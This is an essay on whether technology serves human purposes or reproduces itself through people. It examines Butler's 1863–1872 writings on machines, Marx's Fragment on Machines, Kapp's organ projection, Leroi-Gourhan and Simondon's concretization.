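# Does technology serve human purposes, or do humans serve technology's reproduction?

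## The question and its terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* defines technology roughly as all the things people make to reach practical ends, together with the ways of thinking them up and producing them. That definition almost guarantees that each tool serves a human purpose, but writers have disagreed since at least the 1860s about whether technology as a whole does. The English author Samuel Butler argued both sides in newspaper articles of 1863 and 1865. Philosophers, biologists, engineers and historians of invention have since joined the debate, often using the same few words in different senses.

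### Three views

The *extension view* is the claim that technology extends human organs, abilities and aims, and so is continuous with human purposes. The *autonomy view* is the claim that technology develops by a logic that no person or group chose and that people cannot easily redirect. The *reproduction view* is the claim that technology reproduces through human activity, much as flowers reproduce through bees.

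All of this can be true of one object. A telephone carries its owner's voice further than shouting would, which is what the owner wants from it. Once most of a small firm's customers and suppliers have telephones, the firm can hardly do without one, though nobody decided that firms must have them. Each new subscriber also gives other people a further reason to subscribe and the factory another order to fill, so telephones multiply through people who each get what they paid for.

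The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* reports an example from the anthropologist Dan Sperber. The biological function of fruit is to get an animal to eat it and spread the seeds, and Sperber argues that seedless grapes have kept this function even though they have no seeds to spread. They still attract eaters, and because people like eating them, growers propagate the vines from cuttings, so the vine reproduces by serving a human purpose.

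Some authors hold all three views at once. In *What Technology Wants*, the American technology writer Kevin Kelly calls technology an extension of life and an acceleration of the mind, and also says it has needs and tendencies of its own. In Cool Tools' *Big Systems*, he lists the claims in his book of the same title, including that "We are tools" and that nobody can ban a technology.

The extension and reproduction views differ over why a design spreads widely. It spread because it benefited people, on the extension view, or because its features got people to make more of it, on the reproduction view. These explanations are equivalent for the grape, but not for a design that spreads without doing its users any good. The autonomy view conflicts with the extension view when people want to steer a technology elsewhere and find that they can't.

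### Purpose, function and tendency

A purpose belongs to someone. A maker builds a can opener because they want to open cans, and that desire is a state of the maker's mind.

A function belongs to an object and is what the object is for, so a can opener that will not open cans is defective. Philosophers disagree about where functions come from. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas derive them mainly from a plan for using the object, which the designer develops, has grounds to believe will work, and passes on to users. For Ruth Millikan, a can opener is for opening cans because people reproduced earlier can openers for that effect. A new prototype has no ancestors, so she lets the designer's intention determine its function. Beth Preston rejects that exception. She argues that a culture that uses plates reproduces the intention to make them along with the plates, and that it makes no sense to ask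 whether the purpose or the function came first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artefacts points out that fertility talismans are a problem for accounts of function that rely on ancestry. People have kept making talismans because they believe the objects promote fertility, but on the view now common in Western culture, no talisman ever has. No general account of function has won broad acceptance. Most of the dispute over technology can do without one, as long as nobody assumes without argument that an object with a function does what its users need.

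A tendency is weaker than either. It is only the direction in which a process, such as a river's flow, usually goes. Kelly means tendencies when he says that technology "wants" things. He calls the worldwide system of tools, organisations and ideas the technium, and in the essay *The Technium* he denies that it is conscious: "Its wants are not deliberations, but rather tendencies." He says that large systems full of self-reinforcing feedback lean in some directions more than in others. His language is sometimes stronger. The Common Reader's *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind* quotes him as writing that the system "began to exercise some autonomy" and that it wants to perpetuate itself.

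Even the bolder sentence, "Technology wants to perpetuate itself," can mean that the activities that make up technology usually lead to more of the same activities, whatever the people involved intend. Read this way, it is a testable claim that doesn't attribute to technology a mind or interests that a person could respect or injure. It leaves open whether the result is good for anyone.

### Four questions

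"Does technology serve human purposes?" runs together several questions that can have different answers:

- Did each step serve someone's aim?
- Did anyone intend the overall result?
- Do people benefit?
- Could they change course?

Suppose families on the edge of a town begin buying cars to reach a cheaper shop. When enough of them drive, the shop round the corner loses its customers and closes, and the next family needs a car to buy bread. Every purchase served an aim, but nobody intended this result. It is hard to say whether the townspeople have gained, because the drivers have cheaper groceries but their neighbour without a licence has a long walk. No single family can bring the old shop back, though the council might.

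So defenders of the extension view prove less than they may think when they point out that each step served an aim. People can also benefit from a result that no one intended, and a government can deliberately bring about a result that does harm. People can even be unable to give up something that is good for them. That case is easy to miss because nobody tries to give the thing up, so nobody finds out whether they could.

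The word "human" is also ambiguous. The purposes may be those of a maker, a buyer, a government or most people, and these may differ. Engineering textbooks usually describe design as starting from a client's wish, which engineers translate into requirements, then specifications, then a blueprint. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on technology, only a minority of design tasks begin with a customer who wants a particular artefact. Engineers set many tasks for themselves, for instance when they notice something to improve in an existing product. Such a project still serves the engineer's purpose, but it may serve no one else's.

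"What most people want" is hard to define. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of conditions that sound reasonable in every case. According to the encyclopedia, in most situations with many voters there is no rigorous way to define what the voters jointly want. A majority can still clearly oppose something, and often does. But anyone who claims that technology serves or defeats humanity's purposes needs to specify whose purposes they counted and how.

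### Natural selection and the chain letter

The reproduction view borrows its mechanism, natural selection, from biology. Natural selection is the change that occurs wherever things vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of copies or descendants. The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out similar conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals differ, those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce.

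He also pointed out that the argument does not depend on a particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture instead of genes. It does not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes the larger share. The argument also applies to things that are not alive. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues added RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information, to a mixture of its building blocks and a copying enzyme. Errors in copying produced variants, and under some conditions a variant multiplied faster than the original and came to dominate the mixture, although nothing in the test tube had a purpose.

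A *replicator* is anything that gets copied and whose features affect how often it gets copied. Writers on culture call the replicators they study *memes*. A *host* is the organism or system whose activity a replicator needs in order to be copied, as a virus needs a cell.

Chain letters show how this can work through people who know what they are doing. A chain letter contains a request to copy it and send the copies on. In *Chain Letter Evolution*, Daniel VanArsdale (1998) collected more than 900 dated paper examples and concentrated on "luck" letters, with a promise of good fortune for those who comply and a threat of misfortune for those who do not. He uses "host" to mean a person who reads at least some of the letter and may pass on copies.

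The letters meet all the conditions. They vary, because photocopies fade, typists misread them and some senders add lines of their own. They also inherit text from earlier letters. The claim to have been "around the world four times" appears in a letter from 1944, and in one from 1997 the number is nine. In *Chain Letters and Evolutionary Histories*, Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) drew up a family tree of 33 versions and found that unfamiliar names changed most from letter to letter, while the parts a letter needed to keep circulating did not change at all. Finally, the versions differ in how many copies people make of them.

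That difference can be tiny and still determine which version of a letter spreads, as VanArsdale shows with an invented case. Suppose five recipients in every hundred comply and each sends 20 copies. A hundred letters then lead to a hundred more, and circulation holds steady. If someone adds a line that persuades one more person in the hundred, a hundred letters lead to 120. With a week between one receipt and the next, the number in circulation after *t* weeks is the starting number times 1.2*ᵗ*, which doubles in under four weeks. Twenty letters would become about 26 million in 18 months if the rate held. It could not hold for ever, because people who have just complied with one letter tend to throw the next one away. But this also reduces the older version's circulation. If the older version loses a tenth of its circulation each week, it halves about every seven weeks, even though 99 readers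 in a hundred would respond the same way to either version.

In 1979 a postscript ending "It Works" appeared on one chain letter, and within a few years that letter's descendants had replaced the millions of similar letters that lacked the postscript. VanArsdale thinks the postscript was probably responsible, perhaps partly because it also told readers not to send money.

Richard Dawkins, the biologist who popularised the idea of replicators, wrote that people launch chain letters and that changes in the wording arise in human heads. VanArsdale quotes this without disputing it, but adds that very few of the changes that increased circulation were designed to work as they did, and that some were mistakes. One successful demand for 24 copies seems to have begun as a miscopied demand for five copies within 24 hours.

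The four questions have different answers for chain letters. Each sender had an aim, even if it was only to avoid risking bad luck, but no one intended the wording that billions of letters eventually carried. VanArsdale says the letters did their hosts no real service beyond relieving hopes and fears that the letters themselves had raised. Any recipient could change course by throwing the letter away, but religious and secular authorities condemned chain letters for generations without stopping them. Paper chain letters then nearly died out after 2000.

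A chain letter is an extreme case because, unlike a telephone, it does nothing for its owner. It shows that copying can explain the features of a human product when benefit cannot. Only evidence about machines can show how far this applies to them.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the extension view would be cases in which people wanted an effect before they had the device, then kept the versions that produced it and dropped the rest. Usefulness alone is weaker evidence, because the seedless grape is also useful and fits the reproduction view equally well. A device that kept spreading after it stopped benefiting its users would count against the extension view, especially if the users said they would like to be rid of it.

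According to the autonomy view, technology would have developed in much the same way if other people had been in charge. The view gains support when inventors independently arrive at the same thing, or when governments with different aims try and fail to stop a technology. Evidence against it comes from societies that have the same knowledge but build different things and keep to them. The absence of a plan is poor evidence for autonomy, because people can often reverse what nobody planned.

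The reproduction view needs stronger evidence than its defenders sometimes acknowledge. Lewontin complained in 1970 that biologists had plenty of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism but almost no direct verification. Showing that one design outnumbers another is not enough, because the difference may be due to chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* stresses that the variation must cause the difference in reproduction. Some features spread only because they appear alongside others that help. In many chain letters of the 1990s, a man loses his wife 51 days after receiving the letter, while in older copies it is six days. VanArsdale traces "51" to a misreading of a faded "six". The change spread because it was on the same page as a popular new story about a car, and it may have done little or nothing to help the letter spread.

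*An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) argues that two items can be very similar and linked by a chain of causes without one having inherited its form from the other. For example, a bridge that looks like an earlier one inherited its design if the builder copied the earlier bridge, but not if the earlier bridge only prompted the builder to work out the same shape from the same river and the same steel.

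Anyone who infers a law about technology from the technologies that spread around the world has a selection problem, and needs to know something about those that were never put to use. Good Authority's *Selection bias in the study of chain emails* describes the same problem. It quotes researchers who simulated the spread of such messages and found that most chains stay very small, with virtually no chance that anyone will observe them. The few that grow large enough to study are unusual.

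## Butler and Marx on machines that use their makers, 1857 to 1872

Samuel Butler sailed for New Zealand in 1859, soon after leaving Cambridge, and farmed sheep in the Canterbury settlement. There he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and in December 1862 he explained its theory in a dialogue for *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. He drew one illustration from his own trade, writing that famine improves the cats on a sheep run by killing the weaker ones, much as careful culling improves a flock. Darwin liked the dialogue enough to send it to an editor in the hope of a reprint. It opens *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection of Butler's newspaper writing.

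Six months later Butler applied the theory to machines. Others had come close to doing so. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, quotes the American botanist Asa Gray, who explained natural selection in 1860 using boats. Owners alter their boats, choose the best sort for each use and let the rest wear out, and "if boats could engender", Gray wrote, the alterations would pass to their offspring as they do in cattle. Gray used the comparison to explain animals and plants, while Butler asked what it implied for machines and the people who look after them.

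### The newspaper articles of 1863 and 1865

Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in *The Press* on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. He argued that machines had developed far faster than any animal or plant, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat, and that people were making their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. He expected this power to do for machines one day what intellect has done for people.

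Butler wrote that among machines "subservience to the use of man" has played the part that natural selection plays among animals and plants. People keep and copy the designs that suit them, so designs become more useful. This is *domestication*, selection in which humans control which individuals or designs reproduce. It seems to favour the extension view, since a breed shaped to its keepers' wants ought to serve those wants. Butler drew the opposite conclusion, predicting that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

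Butler called this future a "state of domestication" too, but in a looser sense. He meant that machines would keep people and care for them, and he did not describe machines choosing which people have children. He described people feeding the machines, repairing them, attending the birth of new ones and turning the dead ones into parts. A host can do the same kind of work for a replicator without having a master.

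Butler expected machines to treat people kindly. He argued that people on the whole treat their animals well, and that machines would depend on people as heavily as people depend on animals. If every animal in Britain died and foreign trade stopped, he wrote, the loss of human life would be terrible, and machines would be as badly off or worse if humanity came to an end.

This conjecture, which reappeared in a 2026 mathematical model, has weaknesses visible in Butler's article. A farmer who depends on his animals has a reason to keep them alive and productive, but not necessarily to treat them well. Butler's examples include sheep, and to keep the comparison reassuring he has to claim that meat-eating has added to the animals' happiness. The dependence may not last, either. Machines need people to reproduce only until they have reproductive organs of their own, and the closer they come to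 this, the less reason they have to be kind. Butler thought people might well develop such organs for them, because "man's interest lies in that direction".

The article ends by demanding the destruction of every machine. Butler argued that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves that people are already slaves. But it proves only that people depend on machines. Two parties can depend on each other without either ruling, and Butler had just called the interests of people and machines inseparable.

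Butler returned to England in 1864. On 1 July 1865 a London paper, *The Reasoner*, printed an enlarged version of *Darwin among the Machines*. Four weeks later *The Press* printed "Lucubratio Ebria", in which he rejected the whole idea. The title is Latin for something like "drunken night thoughts". The piece begins with a glass of hot whisky, but in a letter printed just before *Darwin among the Machines* in his published notebooks, Butler assured the recipient that he had written it "upon tea" and had deliberated over nearly every sentence.

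Butler now wrote that it was a mistake to follow "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, in treating machines as living things that will triumph over humanity. He argued instead that machines are extra limbs. Chance and the death of the weak shaped the limbs of other animals, but the ape that learned to carry a stick had added a limb by forethought. In Butler's account, an umbrella is an organ for keeping off the rain, a pocket-book holds its owner's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. The bee, for all her "high civilisation", has no hands and has never added a limb, so she seems to stay the same from century to century. Ernst Kapp and Marshall McLuhan later built whole theories on the idea that machines extend the body.

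Butler described tools as extensions of the body, but he also argued that they alter their owners. In his account, carrying a stick for millions of years accustomed the ape to walking upright, and modern people are "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". If tools helped form the people who use them, nobody can treat human purposes as fixed in advance and then check whether tools serve them.

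In "Lucubratio Ebria", Butler also observed that machines extend the rich further than the poor. A rich man can attach part of a steamship to himself and travel from New Zealand to England, while a poor man can go only as far as his legs will carry him. Butler concluded, half joking, that the main varieties of the human race are the rich and the poor. A train extends anyone who can pay the fare, whereas a loom that others work all day extends the man who owns it. The essay does not discuss what the loom does to the workers.

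### The argument of *Erewhon*

Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) is about a traveller who finds a country whose people long ago destroyed most of their machinery. He translates the treatise that persuaded them. It begins in chapter 23, *The Book of the Machines*, and runs through chapters 24 and 25, which share the title *The Machines*. The treatise wanders a good deal, but its argument is roughly this:

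1. Consciousness once arose on a planet that had none. The fact that machines have little or none now is therefore no guarantee that they never will.
2. Existing machines are harmless. The danger is the speed at which they are changing, which no class of living things has ever matched.
3. Machines lack a reproductive system only in appearance. Anything that systematically produces other machines has such a system, and machines already help to produce nearly all machines.
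4. People have to take part, but this is no objection. Red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, and nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. The bee belongs to that system, and people belong to the machines'.
5. Nor does it matter that no steam engine gives birth to a steam engine. An engine resembles a city more than an animal, and each of its parts has its own special breeders.
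6. Animals improve by struggling with one another. Machines cannot struggle, so they "have got man to do their struggling for them". Anyone who fails to encourage the good machines and destroy the bad ones falls behind his competitors.
7. Machines therefore gain power by being useful: "they serve that they may rule".
8. People can no longer live without machines. If they lost every machine, all machine-made food and the knowledge of how to make more, they would be extinct in six weeks. They cannot destroy everything, so they should destroy whatever they can spare, and do it soon.

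The Erewhonians followed this advice and destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. They settled on that limit after years of arguing over a mangle used by washerwomen. The civil wars that followed the destruction nearly ruined the country.

The most persuasive detail in these chapters is the small knob under the bowl of the traveller's tobacco pipe. An Erewhonian examines it and concludes that early pipes must have had a broad, flat base there, which kept the hot bowl from marking the table. Back in England, the traveller checks and finds that the Erewhonian was right. Someone designing a pipe from scratch would have no reason to add a knob too small for the pipe to stand on. Its survival suggests that makers copied earlier pipes, including their useless parts. The reproduction view requires this kind of inheritance, among other things, but the knob is no evidence that any feature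 of the pipe caused people to make more pipes.

### Whether useful machines can rule

The treatise also discusses the objection that machines will always be servants because they owe their existence to serving human wants. On this view, a machine that stops being useful to people is doomed to extinction, and a steam engine is only a more economical kind of horse.

He answers that the servant becomes the master by steps too small to notice. People who use machines wherever it is profitable do best, and he calls this the machines' art. In his account, machines bear no malice towards people who destroy a whole race of them, provided that a better one takes its place. They punish people only for neglecting them or using inferior machines.

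There is still a mechanism here without the talk of art, malice and punishment. Suppose two mill owners sell the same cloth. One buys a faster loom and cuts his price, so the other must buy one too or lose his customers. Neither is then ahead, but neither can go back, and both will have to buy again when a still faster loom appears. The loom was useful to each buyer at each step, as the objection requires, but it does not follow that the owners together got what they wanted, or that either could have stopped. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, read the chapter similarly, as a picture of people and machines evolving together under market pressure, with the machines as parasites. The mills' customers do get cheaper cloth, though. The treatise's author dismisses gains like this as "material", which is a judgement about what people ought to want.

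It is harder to conclude from this mechanism that machines rule people. When a faster loom replaces a slower one, the slower design loses, which is a victory for "the machines" only if all machines are on the same side, as the author assumes. But in his own account, people are struggling against each other, and some of them win.

In the closing part of *The Machines*, Butler repeats the conjecture that machines will treat people kindly, but he now gives it to people whom the treatise's author is attacking. They expect the machines to rule "with a rod of iron" and yet to treat people well, because the machines will need human help to raise their young. They say most people will accept any arrangement that brings better food and clothing at a lower price. They add that people will be safe only while they remain profitable to the machines, a condition Butler had not spelled out in 1863.

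The treatise's author does not refute them. He says that he has nothing in common with such people, and that he would lose all self-respect if he believed that even his remotest ancestors were other than human. Butler, like other readers who had accepted Darwin's theory, believed that humans had non-human ancestors, so he rested the case against machine rule on a premise he thought false.

Only one Erewhonian seriously tries to defend the machines, and his argument is the one in "Lucubratio Ebria". He says that a spade lengthens the digger's forearm, that man is a "machinate mammal", and that a machine is only a supplementary limb. His one fear is that machines will make people so equal in power, and competition so mild, that the weak will survive and pass on their weakness. The treatise argues that machines drive competition and leave the slow to suffer. Neither side has evidence, and the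 Erewhonians decide that the treatise has the stronger case. Both descriptions can be true, because a loom can lengthen a weaver's arm and also be something that a mill owner cannot afford to do without.

### The clover and the bee

Butler's clover argument succeeds against the objection he aimed it at, because a thing that needs a helper can still reproduce, as clover and viruses do.

But the bee only carries pollen. Clover seeds get their form from the parent plants, and the bee has no idea what a clover plant should be like and no way to redesign it. An engineer can change one part of an engine on purpose, borrow a valve from a different kind of machine, or build an engine from a drawing after the last working example has been scrapped. Each new engine gets its form from people's ideas and drawings, and people produce the new variants as well as choosing among them. Sheep breeding, which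 Butler knew from his own farm, is a closer comparison because a breeder chooses his rams. But he can't design a fleece, so he still has less control over a sheep's form than an engineer has over an engine's.

This doesn't settle the dispute in favour of the extension view. People also wrote every chain letter, yet VanArsdale found that they had designed very few of the changes that made the letters spread. For any machine, the answer depends on how well its designers foresaw which features would lead people to buy and copy it. Selection explains little if they foresaw this accurately, but the comparison with clover regains some force if they tried many variants and buyers kept a few for reasons no one had predicted. Butler gives no example of the second case. The improvements that the treatise's author singles out, such as the governor that regulates an engine's power and the buffers on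 railway carriages, are devices that people designed for the job they do.

Taylor and Dorin report that in a talk in about 1867, the English economist Alfred Marshall imagined a machine that makes others like itself without human help. The copies differ slightly by accident, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel stay active longest, so natural selection would act on them whatever people wanted. Butler's machines multiply only if people choose to make them, so his case depends on showing that people cannot choose otherwise. Competition between mill owners gives some reason to think they cannot. Butler's comparison with clover does not, because the clover feeds the bee that fertilises it, and nobody supposes that either rules the other.

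### How seriously Butler meant it

Some reviewers took the machine chapters of *Erewhon* as an attempt to make Darwin look ridiculous. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition. He called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and said he was surprised that no reviewer had recognised the book they seemed aimed at, which he declined to name.

Samuel Butler told Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that the target of his satire was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), Joseph Butler's defence of Christianity. He called the theory that machines will supplant the human race "obviously absurd". He said he had first worked it out for fun, and had put it in *Erewhon* to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. He hid the target partly because the book already contained as much heterodoxy as it could bear, and partly because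 an explanation would have made the argument less plausible and less amusing.

Butler was writing to a man he admired and feared he had offended, so he may have overstated how little he meant, but his later recollections support what he wrote. He remembered believing more in the theory of machines as limbs, but giving it only a couple of pages in the novel because the other view was more amusing. In his 1901 preface, Butler said that the view of machines as limbs had led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit* (1877), which explains heredity as a form of memory. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin or criticise him.

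Butler's intentions don't affect whether the clover argument is sound, but they make him a poor authority for the prediction that machines will take over. The letter to Darwin is also a fair warning about the method, because the treatise has plenty of bees, horses and potatoes but very little about which machines people had actually built, or why.

### Marx's answer: capital

One passage of the treatise, about the driver of a steam engine, comes closer to the facts of industrial life. The driver stops where other people have told him to, though he appears free to stop whenever he pleases. He obeys them because they give him food and warmth, just as the engine runs because it gets coal and water. The author then asks about "those who drive the driver", but the traveller finds the discussion that follows obscure and leaves it out.

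Karl Marx had already written an answer in his notebooks of 1857 and 1858, the *Grundrisse*. Butler cannot have read them, because they were not published until the twentieth century. Marx begins their best-known pages, the "Fragment on Machines", with much the same idea as "Lucubratio Ebria". He writes that a craftsman brings his tool to life with his skill and makes it an organ of his body.

In a passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, Marx argued that the machine has the skill and strength in place of the worker, and that its movement determines his activity "on all sides". The worker supervises the machine and guards against interruptions. The machine consumes coal and oil as the worker consumes food. The science that makes its parts act purposefully is not in the worker's mind, so he experiences it as an alien power that seems to belong to the machine itself. Marx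 wrote that the machine has a soul of its own, but he located that soul in the mechanical laws acting through it, and the machine's apparent will is knowledge that other people have built into it.

Marx did not think that machinery had taken this form by itself. He used "capital" to mean, roughly, wealth that its owners use to gain more wealth by employing people for wages. In *Grundrisse*, Marx (1973) wrote that the change from tools to machinery is "not an accidental moment of capital" but the reshaping of inherited means of work into a form that suits capital. One reason machinery would suit capital is that a machine stays with its owner, while a craftsman who leaves takes his skill with him.

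The notebooks also contain a more hopeful picture. As machines take over the work, Marx wrote, the human being becomes less a part of production and more its "watchman and regulator". He called machines organs of the human brain, made by human hands, and used the English phrase "general intellect" for a society's shared knowledge. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* connects the phrase with the March of Intellect, a British movement for popular education in the 1820s, and reports that Marx expected such knowledge to weaken the hold of capital. On this account, machines extend the human powers of society as a whole, but the worker at the loom faces a machine that belongs to someone else and contains shared knowledge he doesn't have.

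Scholars disagree about how much weight to give these pages. Heinrich, in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, calls the fragment a misconception that Marx overcame in *Capital* (1867), while *Marx against Marx* treats it as part of Marx's self-education and checks it against the later book. Marx at least kept the idea that the worker is subordinate to the machine. In the chapter on machinery in *Capital*, he wrote that the craftsman uses his tool, but in the factory the machine uses the worker, who becomes its living appendage.

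Like Butler in *Erewhon*, Marx described machines as using people, but he found the reason in the owner's accounts. A machine that runs eight hours a day for 15 years does the same total work as one that runs 16 hours a day for seven and a half. In the second case the owner recovers his money in half the time, with less risk that a better or cheaper machine will make his own worthless first. This gives him a reason to lengthen the working day, even though the machine reduces the labour that goes into each yard of cloth. Marx concluded that machinery in itself shortens labour and that its use by capital lengthens it. He thought workers who smashed machines had not yet learned to distinguish machinery from its use by capital, and by this standard the Erewhonians made the same mistake when they destroyed their machines.

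Marx also had Darwin in mind. In a footnote to the chapter, he called for a history of the productive organs of human beings to match Darwin's account of the organs of plants and animals. He suggested it would be easier to write because people have made their own history but not nature's. In the same footnote, which MR Online quotes, he criticised a natural-scientific materialism that leaves out history, and said that the right method starts from people's actual relations. For a loom, that would mean starting with who owns the mill and who works in it.

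Marx's explanation has a clear advantage over the one in *Erewhon* because it identifies people who have the purpose in question and implies that owners will run the same machines differently when their incentives change. For example, Marx reported that when Parliament shortened the factory day, owners ran their machines faster and gave each worker more of them to mind.

But the owners are not free either. In *Capital*, competition forces each of them to keep up with the rest, like the mill owner who has to buy the faster loom. So no owner could simply drop the purpose that Marx assigns to capital, and Marx has in effect moved the autonomy view from technology to the economy. Factories under other kinds of ownership, with no rivals to undersell, would show how much capital explains. Marx was right to blame capital if the workers there set the pace of the machines. If they still had to follow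 the machines, some of the cause lies in the machinery, or in large-scale production under any kind of ownership.

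## Tools as extensions of body and mind, 1877 to 2025

Butler described machines as extra limbs in a newspaper article, and Marx called them organs of the human brain in notebooks he left unpublished. Ernst Kapp, a German schoolteacher, based a book on the same comparison, and it was arguably the first philosophy of technology. He wrote it after emigrating to Texas, where, according to *Operations of Culture*, he read the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel in the mid-nineteenth century.

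### Kapp's organ projection

In *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* ("Elements of a Philosophy of Technology"), Kapp (1877) argued that the first tools lengthened, strengthened and sharpened parts of the body, and that people gave these tools the shapes of those parts. He called this *organ projection*. A forearm with a clenched fist is a natural hammer, and its simplest copy is a stone on a wooden handle, where the handle corresponds to the arm and the stone to the fist. Similarly, the bent finger became a hook, the hollow hand a bowl and the row of teeth a saw. Kapp thought the hammer's basic form was still recognisable in the largest steam hammer, and that the millstones in a steam mill still did the work of molars.

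Kapp thought toolmakers modelled tools on their own bodies without knowing it. They found the right form more than they invented it, and people recognised the body in the tool only afterwards. Kapp valued tools as a source of self-knowledge because he thought people learn how their organs work by looking at what they have made. An English translation, *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (2018), begins with a Berlin discussion of the early 1860s, which Kapp used to introduce his idea of projection. One speaker remarked that human beings have to invent a way of life where other animals have instinct, and so create themselves.

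The hammer is the best example for this theory, but it doesn't prove that the arm was the model. A longer handle makes the head move faster and a heavier head delivers a harder blow, so someone experimenting with sticks and stones would arrive at much the same shape without thinking about arms. The arm and the hammer may be alike only because the same mechanics apply to both.

Kapp himself put more weight on the telegraph. Urbanomic's *TH12. Global Vertebral Telegraphy & Neural Neuzeit* quotes him as calling its comparison with the nervous system "self-evident". In a commentary on his book, Hölting, Lehmann, Rapp and colleagues report that he took the telegraph as the final proof of his theory. Cables and nerves both carry signals over a distance, and people noticed the likeness after building the cables, as Kapp's theory predicts. But physiologists could also have borrowed the new machine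 to describe nerves. The likeness would then be evidence of how they came to think about nerves, but not of how anyone invented the telegraph. Only evidence from the inventors could distinguish the two explanations, and it is hard to say what evidence of an unconscious model would look like.

The wheel has no bodily model. No human joint can keep turning in full circles, because the nerves and blood vessels that cross it would tear. A cart serves the same purpose as the legs and back, but Kapp claimed a likeness of form. He wrote that only the organ could supply the form of the tool that strengthens it.

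Hölting and colleagues also object that if all technical progress came from unconscious projection, nobody could deliberately use scientific reasoning to look for a new technique, and people could never make anything that went beyond themselves.

A weaker claim survives these objections. In *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* (1957), the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen classified tools by what they do for the body rather than by how they look. Weapons and fire supply abilities that the body lacks, while a hammer, a microscope or a telephone strengthens abilities that it has. Other tools, such as a cart, relieve the body of effort. This version accounts for the wheel, but it makes almost any useful object an extension of the body, so it does little to explain why people have some useful objects and not others.

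### Leroi-Gourhan on gesture, memory and tendency

In *Gesture and Speech* (1964–65), the French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan described human evolution as a long series of transfers in which parts of an activity move out of the body. For example, when someone grinds grain between two stones, the stones are outside the body, but the arm supplies both the movement and the force. A crank on a hand mill fixes the movement, so the arm supplies only the force. A water wheel takes over the force as well, leaving the miller to start and stop the mill. In an automatic mill, the machinery also controls the order of operations.

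Leroi-Gourhan thought memory had moved outwards in a similar way, from speech handed down between generations to writing, then to indexes and card files, and then to electronic machines. On his account, a card index counts as external memory because it does something people used to do by remembering, even though it looks nothing like a brain.

In an earlier book, *L'Homme et la matière* (1943), he had distinguished a technical *tendency* from a technical *fact*. The tendency is general and predictable. A hand-held flint tends to acquire a handle, and a load dragged on poles tends to acquire wheels. The fact is what a particular people actually make, given their materials, habits and neighbours, and nobody could predict it in detail. Axes have handles in many parts of the world, but the wood, the binding and the angle of the blade vary from place to place.

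With this distinction, the autonomy view can be true of the handle but false of the binding. Its weakness is that anyone can list tendencies after seeing what happened. For example, potters in ancient Mexico made small wheeled animal figures, but as far as archaeologists know, nobody there built carts. Leroi-Gourhan could answer that people without draught animals had little use for a cart. That is reasonable, but a tendency that operates only under favourable conditions predicts very little unless someone states those conditions in advance.

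### Simondon's engine

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon (1958) looked for the source of such tendencies in the way machines work. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, he described *concretization*, the process by which the parts of a machine come to do several jobs at once and depend on one another. He called an early engine "abstract" because each part has one job, as in a classroom diagram. In a "concrete" engine, changing one part affects the rest.

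His main example is the cylinder head of an air-cooled engine, which has to withstand the pressure of burning gas and also lose heat. In the first engines, metal fins on the outside of the head only cooled it. In later engines, the fins also act as ribs, without which the head would bend under pressure. A ribbed head can be thinner than a smooth one of equal stiffness, and heat passes more easily through a thinner wall. The fins therefore improve cooling both by adding surface area and by allowing a thinner head.

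The two jobs still conflict a little, because the best position for stiffness may not be the best one for airflow. According to *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, technical progress means reducing such conflicts. Simondon argued that this is why there are far fewer kinds of machine than uses for machines. Human needs vary without limit, but parts work well together in only a few arrangements. Once engineers have found one, factories can produce it in quantity and people adapt their needs to it. A buyer who wants a customized car gets a standard engine and chassis with different trim.

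Here the autonomy view has a mechanism that doesn't depend on competition between mill owners, since physics limits which designs hold together whoever is in charge. Simondon also measured progress separately from usefulness. A car engine from 1956 was more concrete than one from 1910, but it was not better for every purpose. He observed that the 1910 engine could stand overheating that would ruin the later one, and that old car engines ran reliably on fishing boats.

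Simondon probably overestimated how much this mechanism decides. He ranked air cooling above cooling by a water pump, since a pump can fail while a hot engine always gives off heat to the air. He also preferred ignition by magneto, a small generator driven by the engine, to ignition by coil and battery. Yet most petrol cars still have water pumps and batteries. His explanation was that carmakers could tolerate such remnants of abstraction and aircraft makers could not. He also blamed fashion, complaining that manufacturers had removed the starting crank and advertised its absence as modern, although drivers now depended on the battery. But if cost and taste can keep a less concrete design in production for generations, they are also among the main causes of what people build.

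Simondon left the human inventor a large role. Concretization is "not automatic", he wrote, and once a machine's parts begin to obstruct one another, it improves only by a leap, when an inventor redistributes its functions among its parts. He compared a person among machines to the conductor of an orchestra, who sets the tempo but also responds to how the musicians play. He considered full automation a rather low level of technical perfection, because a completely automatic machine is closed to information from outside. In his view, better machines have some behaviour that is not fixed in advance, and people coordinate them.

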